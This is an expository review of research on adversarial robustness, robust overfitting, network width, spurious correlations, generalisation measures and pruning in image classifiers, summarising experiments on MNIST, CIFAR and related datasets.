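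Tiny changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose the right answer's lead is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the lead by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, shifting the lead by only about 0.02.

Real networks are not weighted sums, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

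A successful attack proves that a network is fragile, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have worked. For example, a very confident network can have a loss so close to zero that the gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. If this happens more often in large networks, they will look more robust than they are.

### Ordinary training at different widths

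Mądry and colleagues found that widening an ordinarily trained network made it more resistant to one-step attacks, especially when the attacker could make only small changes to the image. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed that this was real robustness, because the larger networks remained vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss.

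Gupta and colleagues tested whether failed attacks explained the contradictory results. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths with its depth unchanged. They trained each network for 1,000 passes over the data and kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation images. They then attacked each network with PGD at a series of size limits and plotted its error rate against the size of the attack.

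For all three designs, the larger networks had clearly lower error under attack, and their error on unaltered images did not rise with width. In some cases, extra width still improved robustness after it had stopped improving accuracy on unaltered images, so the robustness was not just a by-product of higher accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues checked their attacks with a diagnostic package that has six indicators of known ways gradient-based attacks fail, and none of the six gave a warning. They also repeated the tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and saw the same trend. One of the four uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, and another uses random search, which needs no gradient. These checks make the 2019 objection much less convincing, although no set of attacks can rule out a stronger attack.

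They also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant. The usual upper limit, the product of each layer's largest stretch, was too loose to show any useful trend. For a lower limit, they recorded the steepest change they found in the difference between two class scores, using every test image and 100 noisy copies of each. This slope was lower in the more robust fully connected networks and ResNets, but it was not related to robustness in the convolutional networks.

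The study has several limits. Gupta and colleagues attacked only 1,000 test images per network to save computing time, so an error rate near 50% is accurate to about plus or minus 3 percentage points. Both datasets consist of small, simple images. Choosing each network by its validation accuracy is a form of early stopping, and all the networks had some weight decay, both of which tend to reduce overfitting. The experiment is good evidence against a direct link from size to fragility, but it doesn't test claim 2, because it was not designed to produce overfitted networks. In Von Berg and colleagues' later sweep, every network nearly fitted its training data, and stability also rose with width on these two datasets.

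### Capacity in adversarial training

Under adversarial training, the boundary between classes has to go around a small box of altered images instead of a single point. Mądry and colleagues argued that this requires a more complicated boundary, and so a larger network.

They tested this on MNIST, starting with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 fully connected units, and repeatedly doubling its size. When they trained the smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same answer, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Always answering with the same digit gives about 10% accuracy, the lower end of the jump that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law of robustness. As the networks grew, their loss on the altered training images fell.

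Increasing network size did not make up for training against a weak attack. When the limit on changes to the image was large, networks trained against the one-step attack resisted only that attack and had no robustness to PGD. Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack used in testing. The best MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% against the one-step attack but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the best network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

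So a network can be too small to become robust. But larger networks' lower loss on altered training images shows only that they fit those images better, and the fit may not carry over to new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the error on altered images during adversarial training. The error kept falling on the training set, but on the test set it dropped soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose for the rest of the run. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

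| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The remedy was to stop training early. The table picks the stopping point by test error, which is slightly unfair, but this made little difference. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet18, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the stopping point with the lowest test error.

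Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on the original images against stability under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. The older method of Mądry and colleagues matched this when training stopped early, and the error of TRADES itself rose to 50.6% when training ran to the end. Weight decay, covering patches of the images and blending images all did worse at the end of training than early stopping, although stronger weight decay had been enough to remove overfitting in the language models of Kim and colleagues. Only early stopping combined with extra images labelled by another classifier gave a clear improvement, reducing the error to 40.2%.

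This is a proper test of claim 2, because the network stays the same size while it overfits. It supports the claim only in a narrow sense. The error on altered images rises, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that this was mainly because answers became less stable under attack, not because accuracy on the original images fell. Further training can therefore make a network worse on altered images without making it worse on ordinary ones. The result also concerns only adversarial training. For ordinary training, the main evidence that overfitting causes fragility is still the work of Sanyal and colleagues on wrong labels.

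Rice and colleagues then varied the width of their CIFAR-10 networks. At every width, the final robust error was much higher than the best reached during training, so using a smaller network did not prevent the rise. As width increased, the final error followed a double-descent curve, while the best error kept falling. Nakkiran and colleagues had treated longer training and greater width as two ways to increase effective complexity. Here, longer training reduced robustness at every width, while greater width improved it.

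Rice and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time. Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original, even if the alteration has made that label less appropriate. This creates label noise even when every original label is correct. If the paper is right, the robust error should fall again with enough further training. It also proves that relabelling the altered images can reduce the noise and with it the overfitting.

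A network that fits altered training images perfectly can still be robust on new ones. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many overparameterised networks have almost no adversarial training error and a low robust test error. The proof assumes small attacks, clean data and well-separated classes. If the correct answer varies smoothly enough with the input, the networks need only slightly more parameters than there are training examples.

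Separation seems a reasonable assumption for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement showing that an attack would have to change pixels by at least 0.212 to make images from two different classes identical, which is nearly seven times the usual limit of 8/255. But the theorem uses constructed networks to show that good solutions exist, and it doesn't show that training finds them. Even the constructed networks do worse on altered test images than on ordinary ones.

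### What width does to stability

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted alteration changes the answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues measured the second condition separately and called it perturbation stability. Like the class stability of von Berg and colleagues, it does not depend on whether the answer is right, so it is useful only alongside accuracy.

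The training objective in TRADES has a corresponding form:

loss on the original images + λ · (penalty for changes under attack)

A larger λ gives more weight to stability. Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, researchers often chose λ on a small network and then used the same value on a large one. Wu, Chen and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths, first with the usual λ = 6 and then with a range of larger values. The last three rows of the table below give the best result for each width.

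| Width factor | λ | Accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as width increases, and the widest network is no more robust than the middle one. When λ is tuned for each width, however, the widest network has the highest robust accuracy. The three tuned networks have almost the same stability, about 72%, and the wider ones are more accurate. Greater width therefore does not have to reduce stability. At a fixed λ, the extra capacity mostly improves accuracy on the original images.

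However, the gains from extra width shrink quickly. Going from width 1 to width 5 adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy after tuning, but going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.8. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where the widest network's robust accuracy rose from 30.5% to 33.0% when λ went from 6 to 18.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why wider networks should be less stable. In the regime where training barely moves the weights, they prove that the slope of the loss is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. This is only an upper limit, so the slope itself need not grow with width. Their measurements are better evidence. During adversarial training at the same λ, wider networks generally had steeper losses. Gupta and colleagues mostly found shallower slopes in wider networks, but they used ordinary training and measured the slope of the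 class scores instead of the loss. Without knowing the training method, one can't say whether widening a network makes it smoother.

### Scaling up size and data together

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far size could take adversarial training. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10-style images from generative models. Each training set held between 5 million and 100 million images, and with rare exceptions no network saw an image twice. For images of perfect quality, their formula for the loss under attack is

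loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. Making the network larger reduces only the first term. The second term falls only with more data, and E remains however large both become.

They also worked out how best to divide extra computing power between a larger network and more training images. With good synthetic images, ten times the computing power called for about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest images, it called for 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many images. By this standard, earlier leading methods had divided their computing power badly. With the same computing power as the previous leading method, a network a third of the size was one percentage point more accurate under attack.

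Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the limit of 8/255, three points above the previous record. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was by then close to 100%. The team predicted that accuracy under attack would rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

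Some of the remaining error may come from the images rather than the network. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. The plateau is less certain than the trend, because the forecast extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes the training methods of 2024.

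*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives more direct evidence that data matter. It uses networks in which every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the top class's score leads the second-highest by enough, no alteration within a given size limit can change the answer. The paper's usual limit is a Euclidean length of 36/255, which requires a lead of about 0.2.

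They trained these networks on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the amount of computing the same. Each doubling of the data raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer by about 5 percentage points. More computing without more data helped much less.

Lack of capacity did not limit these networks. When Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network for 3,000 passes without varying the images, its answers were guaranteed correct on almost all of the training images, even for alterations of length 1, about seven times the usual limit. It did much worse on test images. A network can therefore be smooth everywhere and still overfit, as the inequality of More and colleagues suggests.

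This is compatible with the collapse of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks, because a network first needs enough capacity to fit the altered training images at all. Once it has that capacity, the limit is the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful again when training sets grow by a few orders of magnitude. In the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, the data did grow that much, and the best network size grew too.

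### Larger networks and rare groups

Image classifiers can be fragile to changes in the mix of images as well as to attacks on pixels. Suppose nearly all the water birds in a training set appear against water and nearly all the land birds against land. A network that classifies birds by their background will have high average accuracy but fail on water birds photographed on land. To detect this, researchers measure accuracy on each combination of bird and background and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

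Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that larger networks could do worse on rare groups than smaller ones, even when training gave the rare examples extra weight. They explained this through memorisation, using a linear model with a core feature that indicates the class imperfectly, a spurious feature that matches the class in the majority group and contradicts it in the minority, and many noise features that differ between examples.

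Suppose a training set has 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, and the core feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so that its sign is wrong about 16% of the time. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 32,000 exceptions through the noise features, while a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the 100 minority examples. The second model can do this with smaller weights, so training favours it. The spurious feature is wrong on new minority examples, and the memorised noise does not help classify them.

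Sagawa and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than random guessing. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one and a spurious feature much less noisy than the core one. A small model has a reasonable worst-group error on the same data. It cannot memorise the exceptions, so if the rare group carries equal weight, the spurious feature predicts no better than guessing and the model has to use the core feature. Extra weight changes little in a large model, because it already fits those examples.

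This is the best evidence that size can cause fragility, because here the smaller model is the better one. Gupta and colleagues cite it among the findings that conflict with their own, but the two studies measure different things, since a network can withstand small changes to an image's pixels and still classify birds by their background.

The effect also depends on the training method. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the common case in which each example's group is unknown, so reweighting is impossible. They varied the width or depth of BERT, a language model, and of two families of image classifier, starting from either random or pretrained weights. Larger networks never had lower worst-group accuracy than smaller ones. Larger pretrained networks did consistently better on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and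 mismatched backgrounds, and on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

The two studies are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues showed that a large network can lose the benefit of reweighting, while Pham and colleagues studied networks trained without it. Someone who knows which group each training image belongs to might still do better with a small, reweighted network than with a large one under ordinary training. A pretrained network may also have learned to recognise birds before it is trained on the misleading backgrounds, which would make the core feature less noisy and leave fewer exceptions to memorise.

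### Fragility that follows neither size nor overfitting

Large size can therefore cause poor accuracy on rare groups, when a network has enough capacity to memorise the exceptions and training relies on reweighting. Overfitting causes the loss of robustness late in adversarial training, at every width. Neither size nor overfitting explains why ordinarily trained networks, such as the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues tested, are sensitive to small worst-case changes to their inputs, because widening a network tends to reduce this sensitivity and it is severe even in networks with very low test error.

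Prach and Lampert trace the fragility to the data. In their main example, sized for a training set of 50,000, each input has 23 numbers. The first 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed table assigns a class to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last number is tiny, say 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last number is always right, until an attacker changes that number by 0.01 to make it zero. A classifier that looked up the first 22 numbers in the table would be perfectly robust, but the training examples cover at most 1.2% of the table. As a result, averaged over all possible tables, no learning method can reach a robust accuracy of 51%.

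The fragile classifier in this example needs a single weight and does not overfit. It is fragile because the easiest feature to learn is also the easiest to alter.

To see whether photographs have such features, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the space of pixels, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder classified about 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only those classified just 43% correctly.

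They then built a dataset from the first 16 components and the last 2,560, omitting those in between. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on it, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. The features that generalised well were small enough for an attacker to alter, and the larger ones, though easy to fit, generalised poorly. The result comes from one dataset and one way of dividing up its images, and real photographs also contain intermediate features that a robust network can use. With all the components available, Prach and Lampert trained a single design to 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function and to 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy with another.

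## Surveys of many trained networks

In a survey, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks that differ in many ways at once, not only in width as in a width sweep. They measure some property of each network and check whether the networks that generalise best have more of it. A survey can test only the weaker versions of claims 3 and 4, which leave out the "must".

### Sensitivity to small random changes

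Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained more than 335,000 fully connected image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep. Most of their analysis includes only networks with 100% training accuracy, for which the generalisation gap equals the test error.

They measured local sensitivity with the Jacobian norm. A classifier converts its scores into a probability for each class, and the Jacobian contains the slope of every probability with respect to every pixel. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, averaged over the test images. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel typically changes the probabilities by about s times the norm, so a norm of 0.5 and noise of 0.1 give a change of about 0.05.

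On all four datasets, networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that shared every setting but one. Training on random labels raised both the sensitivity and the gap, while training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images (data augmentation) lowered them. Few of the networks trained with augmentation fitted their training images perfectly, which alone could have shrunk the gap, but their test accuracy was also higher in every case.

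The comparison with random labels is better evidence for claim 2 than the overall correlation, because only the labels changed. It shows that fitting noise makes a network more sensitive to random changes in its input, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to an attack.

Of the 2,160 networks in this survey that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the best on new images had the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the simplest network able to fit the data. Large networks also tended to be less sensitive, in line with the later width sweep by Gupta and colleagues. Novak and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that a large network can fit the data in many ways, some of them smooth, while a small network needs extreme weights to do so. Similarly, the weights in the linear model of double descent become extreme when there are only just enough of them to fit the training set.

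Sensitivity is low only near the data. Another experiment measured the Jacobian norm as an input moved along a loop through three training digits. The norm fell sharply near each digit, but it stayed roughly constant along random loops far from any digit. So a network can be smooth wherever real images occur and still have a large Lipschitz constant.

The Jacobian norm has the weakness of depending on the network's confidence. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference in scores. That factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a confident network can have a low norm even if its scores change sharply with the input. Novak and colleagues found some misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

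Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by measuring the scores before they were converted into probabilities. They added random noise to test images and recorded the variance of the change in the average score. They also extended the survey to convolutional networks. Across popular designs trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. In a separate comparison of VGG and ResNet networks, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.65 with test loss, compared with 0.12 for the Jacobian norm of the probabilities.

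These correlations are with test loss, which penalises confident mistakes, not with the share of wrong answers. Multiplying every score by ten changes no answers but raises the sensitivity a hundredfold and the test loss roughly tenfold. Some of the correlation could therefore come from differences in the scale of the scores between equally accurate networks. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest rescaling the scores to reduce it. They also found a relation between sensitivity and error when fully connected networks predicted house prices, a task without classes or probabilities.

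Their results complicate the idea that large networks are less sensitive, because the relation between width and sensitivity depends partly on the starting weights. If every starting weight comes from a standard normal distribution, the sensitivity of an untrained network with M layers of H units is proportional to (H/2)^M, so doubling the width of a four-layer network multiplies its sensitivity by 16. After training from such weights, wide, shallow networks were still more sensitive than narrow, deep ones and had a higher test loss. Novak and colleagues used the usual scaling, which shrinks the starting weights of wider networks to cancel this effect.

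The type of layer mattered more than the number of parameters. When both had 450,000 parameters, a network with a convolutional layer had much lower sensitivity and test loss than a fully connected one. Some convolutional networks also did better on both measures than fully connected networks with fewer parameters.

### Forty measures on the same networks

A researcher who tests one measure on a convenient set of networks can easily find a correlation with generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on the same networks. They gave seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, three values each, which produced 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise the training loss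 alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

Each measure's score is its Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap. A pair of networks is in the expected order if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. The score is the share of all pairs in the expected order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the expected order.

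A measure can score well by tracking only one setting. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that tracks network depth perfectly and is otherwise random, which would score 0.36 across all pairs of networks. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11.

| Measure | All pairs | Only width differs | Only depth differs | Average over seven settings |
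|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

A positive score means networks with lower values of the measure had smaller gaps, as theory predicts. The number of parameters has a negative score, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. If compact means having few parameters, this is evidence against claim 3, even if the claim describes only a tendency.

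The spectral bound's score is also negative, which is the wrong sign. The bound relies on the product of each layer's largest stretch, so this most convenient estimate of smoothness is a poor guide to generalisation. We can't conclude that steep networks generalise better, because the product is too loose an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant.

Of the measures tested, sharpness predicted generalisation best. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues changed all of a network's weights in the most harmful direction they could find, each in proportion to its size, and recorded how large the change could be before the training error reached 10%. A network is sharp if it tolerates only small changes and flat if it tolerates large ones. The result links good generalisation only to robustness against changes in the weights.

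A correlation can also appear because a setting affects both quantities. A higher learning rate, for example, might make a network flatter and also improve its generalisation in some unrelated way. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated how much information each measure added about the gap once they knew one or two of the settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharpness scored 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the true gap with random errors of about two percentage points added. The number of parameters scored 0 because width and depth determine it completely. The researchers call their method only a small step towards finding causes, and they tested only fairly small convolutional networks.

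The rankings also depend on which networks one compares. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. Every measure had at least one set of experimental conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### The share of weights a network can lose

Kuhn and colleagues used the same methods to test a measure of compactness. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest share of a trained network's weights that one can keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. They first removed the 98% of weights closest to zero, by setting them to zero, and checked the training loss. If it was too high, they started again from the trained network and removed slightly fewer weights, repeating this until the loss was within the limit. They didn't retrain the network, so the result describes the weights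 that training found.

A PAC-Bayes bound gave them a reason to expect this share to matter. For networks pruned at random, with noise added to the remaining weights, the main term in the bound on the gap is

√(share kept × squared length of the weights / (4(m − 1)))

where m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and a squared length of 10,000, reducing the share from 60% to 15% halves this term, from 0.17 to 0.09. For many large networks the weights are so long that the bound is vacuous, so the case for prunability rests on the experiments.

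They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width, depth, weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). These are the rank correlations with the generalisation gap. A positive score again means the correlation is in the expected direction.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights kept | 0.65 | 0.22 |
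| Number of weights kept | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Number of parameters | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Size of the weights | −0.61 | −0.11 |
| Flatness under random changes | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Margins | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The share of weights kept predicts the generalisation gap fairly well, while the number kept is almost useless. Both measures rank networks of the same size identically, so their difference in predictive power comes entirely from comparing networks of different widths and depths. Larger networks keep more weights but a smaller share of them, and they also generalise better. The evidence therefore favours reading "compact" in claim 3 as small relative to the network's starting size, rather than as having few weights left.

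Most of the predictive power comes from differences in dropout rate. Among networks that differed only in that rate, the share kept had a correlation of 0.70 with the gap. The average for the other four settings was about 0.10, and the correlations for weight decay and data augmentation were close to zero. Dropout trains a network to work with units missing, which should help it tolerate pruning, and is also a standard way to improve generalisation. It could therefore have produced the correlation without any direct link between prunability and the gap. Kuhn and colleagues conclude from their tests that a direct causal link seems less likely for prunability than for margins, which measure how far the training images lie from the boundary between classes.

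Prunability also resembles flatness, since deleting weights is one way of changing them. Over all pairs, it predicts generalisation clearly better than flatness does, but averaged over the settings the two are almost equal. Pruning and random changes have different effects, however. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, pruning raised the training loss more than random changes of the same size to the same weights. Unlike the random changes, it also sometimes lowered the test loss. In a second network design, pruning never lowered the test loss.

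Kuhn and colleagues compared networks that differ only in width, which removes the influence of dropout. The networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and show double descent. For a small convolutional design, the share kept had a rank correlation of 0.36 with test loss and 0.13 with test error. For ResNet18, the figures were 0.48 and 0.76. But in the ResNets, the size of the weights had a correlation of −0.92 with test error, probably because it grows with width. A measure can therefore rank these networks well just by tracking their width.

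### Accuracy on data from a new source

Another survey, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), measured robustness to a change of data source. It tested more than 3,000 models, each on new data from its training source and on data from a different one. The models included many kinds of neural network, as well as older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests.

For many shifts, accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the shifted data almost perfectly. The relation is a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation when the shifted data were remade versions of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test sets. It accounted for 98% when they were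 satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region where it did worst.

Networks on such a line still lose accuracy. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, a network with 97.7% accuracy on the original source has 91.9% on the shifted one, so its error rate more than triples. A network with 84.1% accuracy on the original source falls to 75.8%. The first network is still more accurate than the second, but neither is robust in the sense of being unaffected by the shift.

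In tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. A larger network's accuracy under these shifts therefore improves about as much as its gain in ordinary accuracy would predict, with no sign that size brings extra fragility.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions:

- On tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data, networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.
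- On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images themselves, it accounted for 93%.
- On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of networks give the same answer to predict accuracy under a shift, without labels for the new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on the original source do worse on the shifted one. They also proved a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Label noise therefore matters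 both for this kind of fragility and for adversarial attacks.

A simple model explains why the line can exist and why it doesn't extend to attacks. Miller and colleagues consider a linear classifier and two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by some factor and also moves their centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, with an overlap of about 1/√d. The shrinking therefore determines nearly all of the change in accuracy, and it affects every classifier by the same rule.

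For example, suppose the shrinking lowers a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 91.9%, and the clouds also move by two standard deviations of the noise. With 3,072 dimensions, a move of that size in a random direction typically changes the accuracy by about half a percentage point, but one aimed directly against this classifier cuts it to 27%. Another classifier with the same ordinary accuracy but different weights might lose much less accuracy from the same move, so ordinary accuracy no longer predicts accuracy after the move.

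### What the correlations leave open

Average sensitivity and worst-case robustness can differ in the same way. The Jacobian norm at an image limits the effect of an extremely small attack, because the slope there is no steeper than the norm in any direction. But real attacks move the image further, and the slope can change along the way.

Two hypothetical digit classifiers, A and B, each have 1% test error. They give the same scores with the same slopes on every test image, so their Jacobian norms are equal. On the images they classify correctly, the right answer's score is 2 higher than the next highest. In network A, this lead falls by at most 1 per unit of distance in any direction, so no change to the image smaller than 2 can alter the answer. Network B is the same except along one direction, where the lead starts to fall sharply at a distance of 0.1 and reaches zero at 0.3.

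Random noise of length 0.5 typically moves an image only 0.5/√784, or about 0.02, along that one direction, so it almost never reaches the collapse. Network B therefore passes the noise test as easily as network A, but an attacker who finds the direction can fool it with a change of length 0.3. The sensitivity surveys would record the two networks as identical. Novak and colleagues and Forouzesh and colleagues make clear that they measured the average case, not the adversarial one.

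Network B also shows that a property can predict good generalisation without being required for it, and the measured correlations allow many exceptions. Prunability's rank correlation of 0.65 means that in about one pair of networks in six, the network that kept the larger share of its weights had the smaller generalisation gap.

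## Pruning experiments that measure test error

The first half of claim 5 is that removing weights from a trained network makes it more accurate on new data. This often happens, but it doesn't show that the network had too many weights, because pruning also disturbs the network and usually involves extra training. Either of these could improve accuracy by itself.

### The pruning cycle

Most of the experiments use magnitude pruning, which treats the weights closest to zero as the least important. It goes as follows:

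1. Train the network to completion.
2. Rank the remaining weights by absolute value.
3. Set the lowest-ranked 20% to zero and keep them there.
4. Retrain the network, then go back to step 2.

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰ of the original number, or about 10.7%. The digit classifier has 79,400 weights, not counting its thresholds, and would keep about 8,500 after ten rounds. After 21 rounds it would keep fewer than 1%.

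Researchers retrain pruned networks in several ways. Fine-tuning continues from the trained weights in small steps (a low learning rate). Learning-rate rewinding also continues from the trained weights, but it returns to the large steps of early training and repeats the rest of the schedule. Weight rewinding does the same after resetting the remaining weights to their values at or near the start of training. With either kind of rewinding, a round takes nearly as long as the original training, so the original training plus ten rounds takes about eleven times as long as training once.

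In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) measured how much accuracy pruning can add. They used weight rewinding and stopped training each network when its error on validation images was lowest.

| Network | Largest gain in test accuracy | Weights left at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.3 points | 13.5% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 3.4 points | 4.6% |
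| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 3.5 points | 11.1% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 points | 26.4% |

Accuracy rose gradually over the first rounds, reached these peaks and then fell. The traditional explanation for the rise is that a network with fewer weights overfits less. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, call this the size-reduction hypothesis and trace it to Optimal Brain Surgeon. This hypothesis conflicts with the width sweeps, in which networks already large enough to fit their training data usually had lower test error when they were made wider. Those results suggest that removing weights from such a network should raise its test error.

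### Pruning as a disturbance

In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) tested whether the number of weights matters at all. They trained two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and removed whole filters from the last four convolutional layers during training. This cut the number of parameters by 42% in VGG11 and 46% in ResNet18. For each architecture, they always removed the same number of filters from the same layers, but varied whether they removed the smallest or the largest filters, and whether they did so in many small steps or a few big ones.

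For each step, they measured instability, the share of test accuracy that the network lost immediately after the removal:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 72%, for example, is an instability of 10%. The networks with larger drops recovered within a few passes over the data and ended up more accurate, although people who prune networks normally try to keep instability low. Stability, which is 1 minus instability, correlated with final test accuracy at −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18.

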